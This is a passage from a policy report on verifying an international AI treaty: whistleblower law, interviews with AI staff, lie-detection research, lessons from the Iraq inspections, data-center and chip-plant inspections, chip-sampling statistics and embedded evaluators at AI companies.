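A 2025 case from China is closer to what a verifier would want. An anonymous author who claimed to work at Huawei wrote on the code-sharing site GitHub that a team there had presented competitors' models as its own work. A group called HonestAGI had already compared Huawei's Pangu Pro model with one of Alibaba's Qwen models and found a correlation of 0.927 between their parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The correlation between similar models usually doesn't exceed 0.7, AIWI reports. Huawei acknowledged only that it had drawn on open-source work, which it called common practice. If Pangu had been a declared model under a treaty, the accusation would have been that its developer lied about how it was made, and the verifier would have had both a measurement and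 a possible witness.

### China's limits on reporting abroad

China encourages some kinds of reporting at home. In 2019 the State Council, China's central government, called for rewarding and strictly protecting insiders who reveal serious violations or major hidden risks. China's 2023 rules on generative AI also let users complain to the authorities about services that break the rules.

AI staff in China who report to foreigners risk prison. Under Article 111 of the Criminal Law, a person who unlawfully gives state secrets or intelligence to a foreign organization normally faces five to ten years, and may face life in especially serious cases. A 2023 revision of the Counter-Espionage Law widened the definition of spying to include other documents and data that bear on national security and interests. The address of a secret data center could easily count as such data.

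### Reporting to an international verifier

American and European staff would also have trouble if they reported to a treaty's verifier. The table compares four possible reports, based on a reading of the rules' wording rather than on court decisions.

| Report | California | EU | US federal bill, if passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model is dangerous but breaks no law | Protects covered employees if the danger is large enough | Office may accept the report; protection is doubtful | Protects staff if the company failed to respond appropriately |
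| A company lies in public about catastrophic risk | Protects any employee | Protects staff if the lie breaks EU law | Protects staff if the lie breaks federal law or the company is neglecting a danger |
| A company hides a training run from the verifier but breaks no other rule | No protection | Protection only if the company also broke EU law, such as the duty to notify | No protection |
| An employee tells the verifier directly | No protection | No clear protection | No clear protection |

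The federal bill's entry in the last row is uncertain because the bill allows reports to "a regulatory or law enforcement agency" without saying that the agency must be American. A lawyer could argue that an international inspectorate counts, but an engineer would be unwise to risk her career on that argument.

She could also be committing a crime. Suppose she works for an American company and tells the verifier about a secret training run. Three kinds of law could apply:

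- **Trade secrets.** The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets people reveal a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, in order to report a suspected violation of law. International officials aren't on the list. If she stole trade secrets knowing that this would benefit a foreign government, she could face up to 15 years in prison for economic espionage.
- **Export controls.** Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national can count as an export, even if the conversation takes place in California. The dates of a training run are unlikely to be controlled technology, but details of how a plant makes advanced chips may well be.
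- **Espionage.** If the run belongs to a secret government project, its existence may be classified. The maximum penalty for passing defense secrets to a foreign government is life in prison, or in some cases death.

A treaty's members would therefore have to change their own laws. The simplest step would be to make violating the treaty illegal under national law. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly requires its members to make the banned activities crimes at home. The hidden run in the table's third row would then be illegal, and existing whistleblower laws would protect many of the people who reported it to their own government.

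That would be enough if the company was deceiving its government. If the government knew about the run or had ordered it, the engineer would need to reach the verifier directly. The law would have to name the verifier as a lawful recipient and state that a report within agreed limits does not breach any contract or break trade-secret, export-control or espionage law. One limit could be Baker and colleagues' ban on handing over code or model files. In the United States this would have to be federal law, because California cannot excuse anyone from a federal crime. It would also have to cover contractors, suppliers and officials, as Article X does.

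In September 2026 the Pentagon did something similar on a small scale when it issued a waiver for people with information about UAP (unidentified anomalous phenomena, or UFOs). Vincent (2026), in *Pentagon offers new ‘targeted legal relief’ for UAP whistleblowers*, reports that they can now speak to representatives of a project called PURSUE without breaking standard NDAs. A treaty could require a standing waiver of this kind for the verifier's staff. But a government could exclude its most secret AI project, or withdraw the waiver once someone started talking.

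People on secret projects also need to know what they are allowed to say. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, runs the government's voluntary tests of frontier models, so its staff may learn a lot about them. Yet an inspector general found that the agency's non-disclosure agreements lack provisions on whistleblowers' rights (Wagner, 2026, *NSA's non-disclosure agreements lack whistleblower-rights provisions*). A treaty could require every secrecy agreement for AI work to include the right to report to the verifier. A state could still leave that right out of the agreements for a team on a secret run, but staff who had signed the usual version elsewhere might notice the omission.

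## Interviewing staff

If the agreement allows interviews, a verifier can choose an employee and question her without waiting for someone to report a violation. The employee may not want to expose her employer, or may not know that anything is wrong. Baker and colleagues distinguish whistleblowers, who reveal violations on purpose, from interviewees, who may reveal them unintentionally.

If B hides a training run behind a false story about customer traffic, the people who handle the real traffic could fairly easily notice that they have fewer chips than the story implies. B can't easily coach them without revealing that there is something to hide. Among the staff with useful information, Baker and colleagues include people who work on a permitted activity that B has altered to cover a forbidden one.

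Other employees have worries that they would share if someone asked. TIME reported in 2024 that the consultancy Gladstone AI had spoken to more than 200 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, for a report commissioned by the US State Department. Many of the workers had serious concerns about safety and about their leaders' incentives. Answering a rival state's questions would be much riskier, however.

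Scher and Thiergart give interviews the same ratings as whistleblower programs and note that both can test loosely defined commitments, which technical methods usually can't. For example, if B has promised to take safety testing seriously, A can't check that with a power meter, but it could ask a tester how many days she had with the model and what happened when she found a problem.

Unlike a whistleblower, someone who accidentally reveals a fact in an interview never agreed to take the risk. B may punish her anyway, and she might not even know why. Article X of the draft treaty protects people who report in good faith, but a government could argue that she hasn't reported anything. It would be safer to protect everyone the verifier interviews.

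### Setting up an interview

If B picks the interviewees, it will pick loyal people and prepare them, so A should choose them instead. Random selection works well if many people know about the violation. Suppose B's AI project has 500 staff, of whom 30 know something useful. If A interviews 25 people at random, it has about an 80% chance of reaching at least one of the 30. With 50 interviews, the chance rises to 96%. But if B limits the secret to five people, 25 interviews have only a 23% chance of reaching any of them, and anyone reached must still let something slip.

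A can improve these odds by mainly interviewing people who work near the largest groups of chips, while choosing some others at random so that B can't predict who will be interviewed. A also needs to know that the staff list is complete and that the people on it do the jobs B claims. The checks for whistleblower visits would work here too, and A can also ask each person who they work with and see whether those names are on the list.

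Scher and Thiergart recommend interviewing staff in neutral locations, with guarantees of privacy and safety. The building that Baker and colleagues propose for whistleblowers would be better than a meeting room in B's office, where B could hide a microphone. If B already has to send staff there regularly, A could use the same visits for interviews, and B would not know whether an employee had volunteered something or just answered questions.

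The parties also have to decide who else may attend interviews. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors interview staff at a facility, but only in the presence of the inspected state's representatives, who can object to questions they consider irrelevant. If the head of the inspection team insists that a question is relevant, the team puts it to the state in writing. These rules protect secrets and may be good enough for questions about how equipment works. They would be a serious weakness in an AI agreement, because an engineer is unlikely to contradict her government in front of its representative.

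B has reason to worry that A could use private interviews to collect trade secrets. Harack and colleagues think that checks based on people expose much more than checks based on hardware, and may not suit sensitive work. Baker and colleagues would therefore restrict A's questions in much the same way as during whistleblower visits.

Wasil and colleagues suggest *semi-structured* interviews, in which the interviewer prepares topics but can follow up on unexpected answers. They write that interviewing key staff during an inspection of an AI developer could bring out security concerns and help inspectors judge the company's safety culture. Regular in-person interviews could also give a whistleblower a way to speak if her government blocks her messages. Akash Wasil and co-author Tom Reed also worked on a separate 2024 paper about using such interviews to understand the capabilities and risks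 of frontier AI.

*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows what interviews with AI staff can cover. It draws on interviews with 25 researchers, including current and former research scientists at frontier AI companies. The interviewers first explained how they would protect the researchers' anonymity. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered whether AI would automate AI research, how organizations would decide what to deploy, and which risks and red lines governments should consider.

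Those were questions about opinions, asked of volunteers. A verifier would want more facts, and might ask an engineer:

- What did your team work on in May, and who asked for it?
- Did you get as many chips as you had expected?
- What broke, and how long did it take to recover?
- Which safety tests did the model fail, and who saw the results?
- Has anyone asked you to leave something out of a record?

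The first three have the advantage of sounding like small talk about work. A loyal engineer will be on her guard if asked about secret training runs, but she may be happy to complain about a shortage of chips.

Before the interview, A should write down the answers it would expect if B's declaration were true. Otherwise, it may be tempted to interpret whatever the engineer says to fit its suspicions. It can then compare her answers with the declaration, her colleagues' answers, and documents. One person with experience in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that changing an existing chip's design normally requires several layers of approval and leaves a paper trail. So if an engineer describes a change, A knows which documents to ask for.

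### Three engineers and one month

Suppose B declares that a hall of 10,000 chips answered customers' requests throughout May, apart from small tests that used less than 1% of the available time. May has 744 hours, so B has to account for 7.44 million chip-hours.

A questions three engineers on the same day, in separate rooms, so that they can't compare notes. The first maintains the software that answers customers and says that May was busy but normal. The second assigns jobs to chips and says that the hall served customers all month.

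The third repairs network equipment. A asks him about the worst fault he dealt with that month. He remembers a switch that failed around May 12 and says the job had to go back to its last checkpoint, so the team lost four hours of work.

A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of a model partway through training. If a switch fails in a hall that handles customer requests, some requests fail or move to other chips, but nobody loses four hours of progress. The engineer thinks he has described a bad switch, and he may not know what B declared.

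A shouldn't accuse B yet. The engineer could be thinking of another month or another hall, or the job could have been one of the permitted tests. Honest people often make mistakes like this. If each of the three engineers answers 20 questions and gets 5% of them wrong, A should expect three wrong answers even if B is innocent. So A keeps the same tone, asks him roughly how many racks the fault affected, and moves on.

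Next, A requests the scheduling records, which list which job each chip ran and when. To protect the engineer, it asks for records from three halls over three months. If the records show a training job on 64 chips for two days, the job used 3,072 chip-hours, or about 0.04% of the month's total. In that case, the engineer saw a small test and B is cleared. If one job held nearly all the chips for all of May, B's declaration was false.

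B might have altered the records. To check, A could compare them with power readings or interview the second engineer again. Baker and colleagues suggest a series of steps for ambiguous evidence like this. A would first ask B to explain, then concentrate its checks on the suspicious area, for instance by interviewing more people who work there. If that didn't settle the matter, A could ask for more intrusive access. In an extreme case, it could demand that B turn off some or all of its chips during the investigation.

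A never had to decide whether any of the three engineers looked honest. This matters because people are bad at judging that.

### Can an interviewer tell who is lying?

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents, covering 24,483 people who had tried to tell lies from truths without special aids or training. The participants were right 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They recognized 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies.

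This means they judged 47% of the lies to be lies, but also 39% of the truths. So A learns very little when its interviewer thinks an engineer is lying. Experience didn't seem to help much, as police officers and others who judge honesty for a living did about as well as everyone else. Bond and DePaulo also found that people look more deceptive when they badly want to be believed. An honest engineer who fears for her job might well look more deceptive than a relaxed liar.

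A polygraph, which records signs such as breathing, sweating and blood pressure during questioning, does better than this. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review by the US National Research Council, found 57 studies that met its minimum standards. Most were laboratory experiments about a specific event, such as a mock theft. The review concluded that the polygraph can tell lies from truths "well above chance, though well below perfection" in people who haven't trained to beat the test.

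But "well above chance" is not enough when very few people are guilty. The Council imagined testing 10,000 government employees, ten of whom are spies, with a polygraph more accurate than it thought likely in practice:

| How the examiners set the test | Spies who fail | Innocent people who fail | Spies who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| To catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 |
| To protect innocent people | 2 | 39 | 8 |

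With the first setting, only about one in 200 people who fail is a spy. With the second, it is about one in 20, but most of the spies pass. A would face the same problem if it tested everyone at a large company to find a few people who knew about a secret run. The Council also warned that people may be able to learn to beat the test, and a state would have the time and money to train them.

Interviewers do better when they have evidence and don't reveal it too soon. Maria Hartwig, a psychologist who studies police interviews, tested this with colleagues in 2006. They asked 82 police trainees to interview one mock suspect each. Half of the suspects had stolen a wallet from a briefcase, and the other half had touched the briefcase for an innocent reason. The trainees knew some of the evidence against their suspect. Those taught to ask about the events first and bring up the evidence later judged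 85% of the suspects correctly, compared with 56% for those without this training.

The technique works because innocent people usually mention touching the briefcase, whereas guilty people often avoid the subject or deny it. The interviewer can then compare what they said with the fingerprints.

A could do this with a power meter. Suppose its readings show that B's hall drew the same power day and night, although customers usually send fewer requests at night. If A mentions the readings first, a manager hiding a training run can say that the chips process documents during quiet hours. If A first asks him how demand changes over the day, he may describe a large drop at night. He would then have to explain why the meter doesn't show one.

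Later results are encouraging but less dramatic. In 2014, Hartwig, Pär Anders Granhag and Timothy Luke combined several experiments and found that liars contradicted the evidence more than truthful people did, especially when the interviewer held the evidence back. Two years later, Luke and colleagues tried the training on 59 American law enforcement officers. The trained officers were right 65% of the time, compared with 43% for the others, but they still misjudged about one suspect in three.

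The technique also depends on suspects not knowing what evidence the interviewer has. In another experiment by Luke and colleagues, guilty suspects gave fuller and more consistent accounts if they knew there might be evidence against them. B would know about any meter installed in its data center under the agreement, and could make sure its staff's stories fit the readings. A would probably get more from evidence B doesn't know about, such as a remark by another engineer.

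The engineers may have rehearsed together. Granhag and colleagues found in 2003 that pairs of liars who had prepared a story agreed with each other at least as well as pairs telling the truth, so A can't treat agreement as proof of honesty. It needs to ask about things the engineers didn't think to prepare.

In *Outsmarting the Liars* (2009), Aldert Vrij and colleagues interviewed pairs of people who either had eaten lunch together or were pretending they had. The liars could handle the obvious questions, such as what they did in the restaurant. They had more trouble when the interviewers asked where things were and had them draw the restaurant's layout. By comparing partners' answers to these unexpected questions, the researchers could classify up to 80% of the pairs correctly.

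A might similarly ask each engineer where everyone sat during the weekly meeting about the customer service, or what was on the screen when the switch failed. B has little reason to object to these questions, because the answers are useless to a spy. However, the experiments used volunteers who had little to lose, and none tested people who had months to prepare and might go to prison if they made a mistake.

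Baker and colleagues note that better lie-detection technology could make interviews fairly reliable, but they don't recommend developing it because it could be abused. Governments could use it to question dissidents, journalists or their own officials about their loyalties. It could also damage the verification system. B could ask every employee who came back from A's building whether she had reported anything, and a reliable machine would expose the whistleblowers. A could also abuse it by asking an engineer yes-or-no questions about B's secrets and watching how the machine responded to her denials.

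### What UN inspectors learned from Iraqi scientists

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations sent inspectors to Iraq to find and eliminate its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs and its longer-range missiles. They interviewed many Iraqi scientists and officials, usually with government representatives, known as minders, in the room.

Interviews under these conditions could still produce results when the inspectors had something to compare the answers with. Iraq denied ever producing biological weapons, but the inspectors learned that it had imported nearly 40 tonnes of growth medium, a food for bacteria, in 1988. Iraqi officials said it was for testing samples in hospitals. The inspectors calculated that the country's hospitals needed less than 200 kilograms a year, so the imports would have lasted about 200 years. On July 1, 1995, Iraq admitted producing biological agents.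 It admitted putting them into weapons only after Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, defected that August.

Inspectors left Iraq in 1998 and returned in November 2002 with much stronger rights. Security Council Resolution 1441 gave them "immediate, unimpeded, unrestricted, and private access" to anyone they wanted to interview. They could exclude Iraqi officials, hold interviews in a place of their choice inside or outside Iraq, and help interviewees and their families to travel.

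Inspectors in Iraq first had difficulty finding the right people to interview. Hans Blix, who led the inspections for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, told the Security Council on January 27, 2003, that Iraq had supplied about 400 names. Earlier inspectors had interviewed or identified more than 3,500 people who had worked on those programs. Without their records, Blix would not have known that the list was short. A verifier of an AI agreement would start without such records, which is a good reason to begin collecting names as soon as the agreement takes effect.

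The interviews were harder to arrange. By late January, the inspectors had asked 11 people in Baghdad to speak in private, and all 11 had refused to speak without an Iraqi official present. Blix suggested that they might want evidence that they hadn't said anything the authorities disliked. This makes sense, because a scientist who speaks to inspectors alone can't prove she wasn't the source if Iraq later learns that they have damaging information. Some interviewees wanted to record the conversation, probably for the same reason.

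On March 7, with war close, Blix reported that 10 of the 38 people invited had accepted his terms, seven of them in the previous week. Even these interviews took place in Iraq, where he thought outside influence was hard to rule out. He intended to request interviews abroad soon, but the inspectors left on March 18 without holding any. He had been uneasy about interviews abroad from the start, saying that his organization was not "a defection agency". A scientist who accepted would also have had to consider relatives who stayed in Iraq.

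An AI agreement could reduce some of these problems by making private interviews compulsory and routine, like the whistleblower visits, so that no employee would have to explain why she agreed to one. Resolution 1441 required Iraq to allow private interviews but left each scientist free to refuse, so in practice the government's influence determined whether scientists agreed.

Interviews helped to settle why Iraq had tried to buy high-strength aluminum tubes. The United States claimed that they were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, while Iraq said that they were for 81-millimeter rockets. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which ran the nuclear inspections, interviewed Iraqi staff and compared what they said with design documents, purchasing records and minutes of committee meetings. Together, the interviews and documents explained why Iraq had wanted such precisely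 made tubes. The agency concluded in March 2003 that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges, and investigators who searched the country after the invasion also found the rocket explanation more likely.

Iraq said it had destroyed its chemical and biological weapons in 1991, but it could not produce complete records. In early 2003, it gave Blix the names of many people who had taken part in the destruction. Blix replied that if Iraq could still identify these people, it should surely also have records of what they had destroyed. He also said it was now even more important to interview witnesses without outside influence.

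The investigators who arrived after the invasion found no stockpiles. Many of the scientists who had denied that Iraq still had such weapons had been telling the truth, but their denials had little credibility because there were minders in the room or secret police outside it. Even an innocent B therefore has a reason to let its staff speak in private.

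## Inspectors at data centers and chip plants

An inspector can collect evidence even if no one agrees to talk. In a data center she can count the chips, read their serial numbers, examine seals and cables, and compare the building with B's declaration. But she can't see what the chips compute, because a rack training a forbidden model looks much like one answering customers' requests.

Some of what an inspector can see limits what the chips could be doing. For example, Scher and Thiergart suggest wiring AI chips in groups of 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything else. The chips could still be used to answer text requests, but using them in a large training run would be inefficient. An inspector could check the cables without knowing anything about the software.

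Inspectors can't fully rely on serial numbers, because B could put a declared chip's number on a different chip. Scher and Thiergart prefer an identifier based on a secret key inside the chip, or on tiny physical differences that B can't copy. Seals also help. Wasil and colleagues cite the seals that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses for nuclear material, which each have a unique identifier and show whether anyone has opened them. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that AI hardware should similarly reveal tampering, since making it tamper-proof is unrealistic.

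Chip plants matter because A can't tell whether B has declared all its chips without knowing how many B has. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced chips, according to Scher and Thiergart. Wasil and colleagues think inspectors could estimate a plant's maximum output from its floor area or its number of lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon wafers. Inspectors could also take chips from the production line and check them for any required monitoring circuits.

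The estimate of output would be rough, though, and could miss a secret run as small as B's. About 60 of the largest AI chips fit on one wafer, so B would need around 200 wafers, allowing for rejects, to make its 10,000 chips. A large plant can process more than 1,000 wafers a day. To detect the run, A would therefore need production records, or people watching what leaves the plant.

### One visit from notice to report

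No treaty sets rules for visiting AI data centers, so the timings in this example come mainly from the INF Treaty. In that 1987 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers.

A tells B that a team of inspectors will land in 16 hours, but not where it wants to go. B has already approved the inspectors. A few hours after landing, the team chooses a hall where B has declared 10,000 chips. B then has one hour to stop moving equipment in or out of the hall, and nine hours to get the team there.

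At the site, B's staff hand over a floor plan and a list of chips by rack. The inspectors walk around and then plan the rest of the visit, as chemical weapons inspectors do. They count the racks and compare the rooms, cooling equipment and power lines with the floor plan. If they find a locked room that isn't on the floor plan, B has to explain it.

Next, they pick serial numbers at random from B's list. One of B's technicians pulls out each server, and an inspector checks the chips' identities and seals. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposes a further check that would reveal something about what the chips computed. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model in its memory, and A would compare the fingerprints with B's records of its training runs. Harack and colleagues note that the hardware for this isn't available yet.

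The inspectors also read the power meter. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts, so 10,000 should draw about 13 megawatts. If the meter shows 20 megawatts, the extra power could be going to about 5,000 undeclared chips. It could also be going to ordinary computers, or some of the declared chips might be older and less efficient. This check works best in a hall with only one type of chip.

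Before leaving, the team shows B its preliminary findings. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the two sides have 24 hours to review them and clear up ambiguities, and the inspectors have ten days to write a final report. Here, the inspectors might report that B declared 10,000 chips, that the team counted 9,984, and that B said the other 16 were away for repair. They might add that the hall drew 20 megawatts and that B refused to open one room. They would leave A to decide whether B had broken the agreement.

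### Routine visits and permanent monitoring

Weapons treaties give inspectors very different amounts of access:

| Treaty and type of visit | Notice | Number |
|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty, short-notice visits | 16 hours before landing; site named after arrival | 20 a year at first, later 15, then 10 |
| New START, the US–Russian nuclear treaty that expired in February 2026 | 32 hours before landing | 18 a year |
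| Chemical Weapons Convention, routine visits to industry | 48 or 120 hours for most plants, depending on the chemicals | About 240 in a normal year |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, challenge inspections | 12 hours before landing | None so far |
| IAEA safeguards, routine inspections | 24 hours to a week, with some unannounced | More than 2,000 a year |
| IAEA Additional Protocol, extra access | 24 hours, or 2 if inspectors are already on site | Over 100 in a typical year |

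The US–Soviet and US–Russian limits applied to each side separately. They were diplomatically useful because a state could use one of its 20 visits without accusing the other side of anything. If A had a similar allowance, it could visit a data center it was worried about and treat the trip as routine.

The INF Treaty banned the SS-20 missile but allowed the Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk to keep making the SS-25, whose first stage looked very similar. Occasional visits would not have been enough, so the treaty let up to 30 American inspectors live near the factory and watch its gate around the clock, measuring large vehicles and X-raying missile canisters. Soviet inspectors did the same job at a plant in Utah. START I, a 1991 treaty on longer-range nuclear weapons, also provided for continuous monitoring at some plants.

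A chip plant that makes both permitted and restricted chips would pose much the same problem. Inspectors at its gate could check that every AI chip leaving the plant appears in a register, and a second team could check the chips in at the data center. Cameras could do some of the monitoring. Scher and colleagues note that the IAEA increasingly supplements its visits with round-the-clock surveillance.

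The Additional Protocol grew out of a failure in Iraq. Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material Iraq had declared at Tuwaitha, its main nuclear research center, while Iraq secretly worked on a bomb in other buildings on the same site. In states that accept the protocol, inspectors can ask to see other buildings on a declared site and can visit certain places away from declared sites. An AI agreement could similarly let inspectors visiting one hall ask to see the building next door.

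### Why nobody has used the challenge inspection

A *challenge inspection* lets a state demand a visit to a place it suspects, declared or not. The Chemical Weapons Convention has the strongest version. The accused state has no right to refuse the visit, and the convention's 41-member Executive Council can stop it only with 31 votes within 12 hours. Scher and colleagues' draft AI treaty has nearly the opposite rule, requiring consensus for inspections.

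Yet no state requested a challenge inspection between 1997, when the convention took effect, and July 2025, according to the *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention's inspections. There is no sign of a request since then, even though members have made serious accusations. In November 2026, Britain accused Russia of using riot control agents on the battlefield in Ukraine. The Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* called for the OPCW to identify those responsible as the next step.

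One reason is that states have found gentler options. The OPCW has carried out special missions in Syria, Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Britain invited the OPCW to take samples after the Salisbury poisonings in 2018, and Germany did the same after Alexei Navalny was poisoned in 2020. The samples came from British or German territory or from patients there, so inspectors did not need to enter a Russian laboratory. States can also ask for an explanation. OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026) refers to a joint request for clarification that France and at least one other member made in March 2026.

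An AI verifier would have fewer alternatives to on-site inspection. A secret training run leaves no poisoning victims for A's hospitals to examine, and most of the physical evidence is inside B's building.

Challenge inspections are also politically risky. A state that demands one may have to reveal how it got its information. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim innocence and demand an inspection in return. States may also refuse to be inspected. In 1993 North Korea refused the IAEA's demand for a special inspection of two suspected nuclear waste sites, and then announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A 1998 US law lets the president refuse a chemical weapons challenge inspection that might threaten national security. If Congress attached a similar condition to an AI agreement, China would probably want one as well.

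Even a cooperative state can delay a challenge inspection. Under the convention, the team may have to wait up to 108 hours after landing before it gets inside the disputed area. With the 12 hours' notice, B could have five days to prepare. B could easily stop a training run and delete files in that time, but removing 10,000 chips would be much harder. In eight-chip servers that weigh about 130 kilograms each, they come to more than 160 tonnes, and the inspectors are allowed to watch vehicles leaving the site while they wait.

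Simple preparations can also save time. By May 2025, 51 of the convention's 193 members hadn't told the OPCW where its inspectors should enter their territory, and 29 offered inspectors visas valid for a year or less. An AI agreement could require states to arrange inspectors' visas, airports and radio frequencies before it takes effect.

### What managed access protects

States are more willing to admit inspectors if they can hide unrelated secrets. Under *managed access*, states agree in advance on what the inspectors can see and how. During New START inspections, for instance, the host could put covers over the warheads on a missile, so that the other side could count them without seeing their design. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a state to remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers during a challenge inspection. But the state must make every reasonable effort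 to show in another way that what it has hidden does not violate the convention.

Harack and colleagues think that data centers are well suited to inspection. An inspector who relies on her eyes and ears will mostly notice the building's layout, the hardware and the connections, which she came to check. States can make inspection easier by keeping AI chips away from military bases. It is harder to rule out spying by inspectors, especially with hidden equipment.

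B could turn off its screens, limit inspectors to fixed routes, and have its own technicians handle the servers. If B doesn't want foreigners in the building at all, Shavit suggests removing sensitive parts such as storage from the selected servers, then taking the servers to a neutral site. A would then learn less about the building and its wiring. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would limit visits to the largest clusters of chips. Inspectors could check a few randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering with the remote monitoring.

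Some protections that make sense at a chemical plant would ruin a data center inspection. For example, if B could log off its computers, it could also stop the job that A came to find. A should therefore insist that the chips keep running and that B preserve their activity records, even if the inspectors can't read them on the spot.

Who chooses the closed rooms also matters. Suppose a site has 100 rooms. If B may close any ten, it will put the secret run in one of them. If A may instead open any ten, chosen at random, it has a 10% chance of opening a particular room on one visit and about a 72% chance over 12 visits. This works only if B can't move the chips between visits.

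### How many chips to check

Inspectors don't need to check every chip to detect large-scale cheating. If a fraction *f* of the chips is altered, a randomly chosen chip has a probability of 1 − *f* of being sound. The probability that *n* such chips are all sound is (1 − *f*)^*n*. For A to have a probability *C* of finding at least one altered chip, it must check

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *f*)

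chips, rounded up. For *C* = 95% and *f* = 1%, this gives 299.

| Share of chips altered | Checks for a 95% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The total number of chips hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. If B altered 10,000 of its 200,000 declared chips (5%) for its secret run, 59 checks would probably be enough to find one.

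The formula assumes that A picks each chip at random and always recognizes an altered one. Both assumptions could easily fail. If an inspector notices only half of the altered chips she examines, A needs 598 checks instead of 299. If B's alterations are undetectable, no number of checks will help.

If B altered whole servers, checking all eight chips in a server would reveal no more than checking one. Inspectors could save time by opening only 38 servers and checking all 304 chips in them, but A's chance of catching B would then fall from 95% to about 32%. B could also say that the altered chips were away for repair, so A should include missing chips in the sample and ask to see them later.

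The biggest problem is an undeclared site. If B's 10,000 altered chips are in a hidden data center, they aren't on the list A samples from, so A could check every declared chip and still find none of them. The 95% applies only to chips on the list, not to B's compliance as a whole.

Syria shows how long such a gap can last. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared its stockpile, but the OPCW came to believe the declaration was incomplete. After Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the new government let inspectors look for what was missing. The OPCW (2026) reported that over 100 locations may have been involved in the chemical weapons program, and that it had visited 20 of them since March 2025. Inspectors have since found undeclared chemical weapons, according to Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*. If inspectors visit 20 more locations each year,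 the search could last at least four more years, even with a cooperative government.

### Too many chips for the inspectors

There are millions of AI chips in the world, and Harack and colleagues say that inspecting all of them frequently would be infeasible. They would therefore leave continuous monitoring to devices and have inspectors check the hardware when a data center joins the system, recheck small parts of it after repairs or a challenge, and examine random samples where a check has to happen on site.

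Shavit estimated how many inspectors the random sampling would require. Suppose there are 10 million chips worldwide, each about three times as fast as an H100, and A wants a 90% chance of catching any run of about 10^25 operations within 30 days of its end. Such a run could use as few as 1,300 chips for a month, so A would have to check about 19,000 chips a month, or 232,000 a year. If an inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, somewhat fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

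That estimate depends on chips that log their own activity and on a complete list of their owners. It also leaves out the initial check of B's 200,000 chips, which would take 200 inspectors a year at the same rate. A could start with the largest data centers, or check a sample in each and accept some uncertainty.

Inspectors will probably be needed most at the beginning. Ansari cites an estimate that meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread. Scher and Thiergart note that more physical access can often make up for missing technology, and that visits to count chips and install cameras could start immediately. But a new inspectorate would have to hire and train people when it had the fewest devices to help them. It would also have to compete with AI companies for hardware specialists.

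Keeping experienced inspectors could be difficult too. The OPCW normally limits staff to seven years, which it says makes it hard to maintain the right mix of skills. In November 2024, its members agreed to let it rehire former inspectors.

An inspectorate also depends on government funding. *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) reported in October that the United States had halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. By then it had paid only 20% of its €17 million contribution to the OPCW for the year, according to a Reuters report relayed by Al-Ahed News in *Iran’s Araghchi Slams US for Undermining Global Chemical Weapons Watchdog*. The OPCW was short about a quarter of its €83 million budget, and its director-general warned that operations, including missions to Syria, could stop in December. If an AI inspectorate got most of its money from the United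 States and China, either country could stop inspections by withholding funds, without formally refusing an inspection.

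## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. She sees far more of the work of building a model than an inspector who visits a data center a few times a year, who can count chips but misses most of that work. In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that six embedded evaluators had office space at the company. Anthropic let them in voluntarily and no treaty governs their work, but they are the nearest thing the AI industry has to resident inspectors.

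### What an evaluator can see from inside

Outside testers usually get limited time with a finished or nearly finished model. They can learn what the model does, but not how the company came to release it.

Suppose a company promises to stop training any model that fails a test for helping with cyberattacks. The model passes just before release, and an outside tester confirms the result. An evaluator embedded in the company might have seen the model fail the same test three times during training. She might also have read an engineer's message asking whether those failures counted, and attended the meeting where a manager switched to an easier test. She could then have asked the engineer about it informally.

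Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes similar advantages. Embedded evaluators can observe models during training, follow decisions about building and deploying them, and speak directly to staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants them to check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, to report incidents, and to help assess the training process as well as the finished model. He has also admitted that, however long the company's own reports are, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

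Under a treaty, an evaluator could also learn about a forbidden training run before it began, for example from a request for chips or a hiring plan. But if the company keeps a secret project on a separate network in another building, an evaluator with an employee's access may know no more about it than the employees who don't work on it.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have done since September

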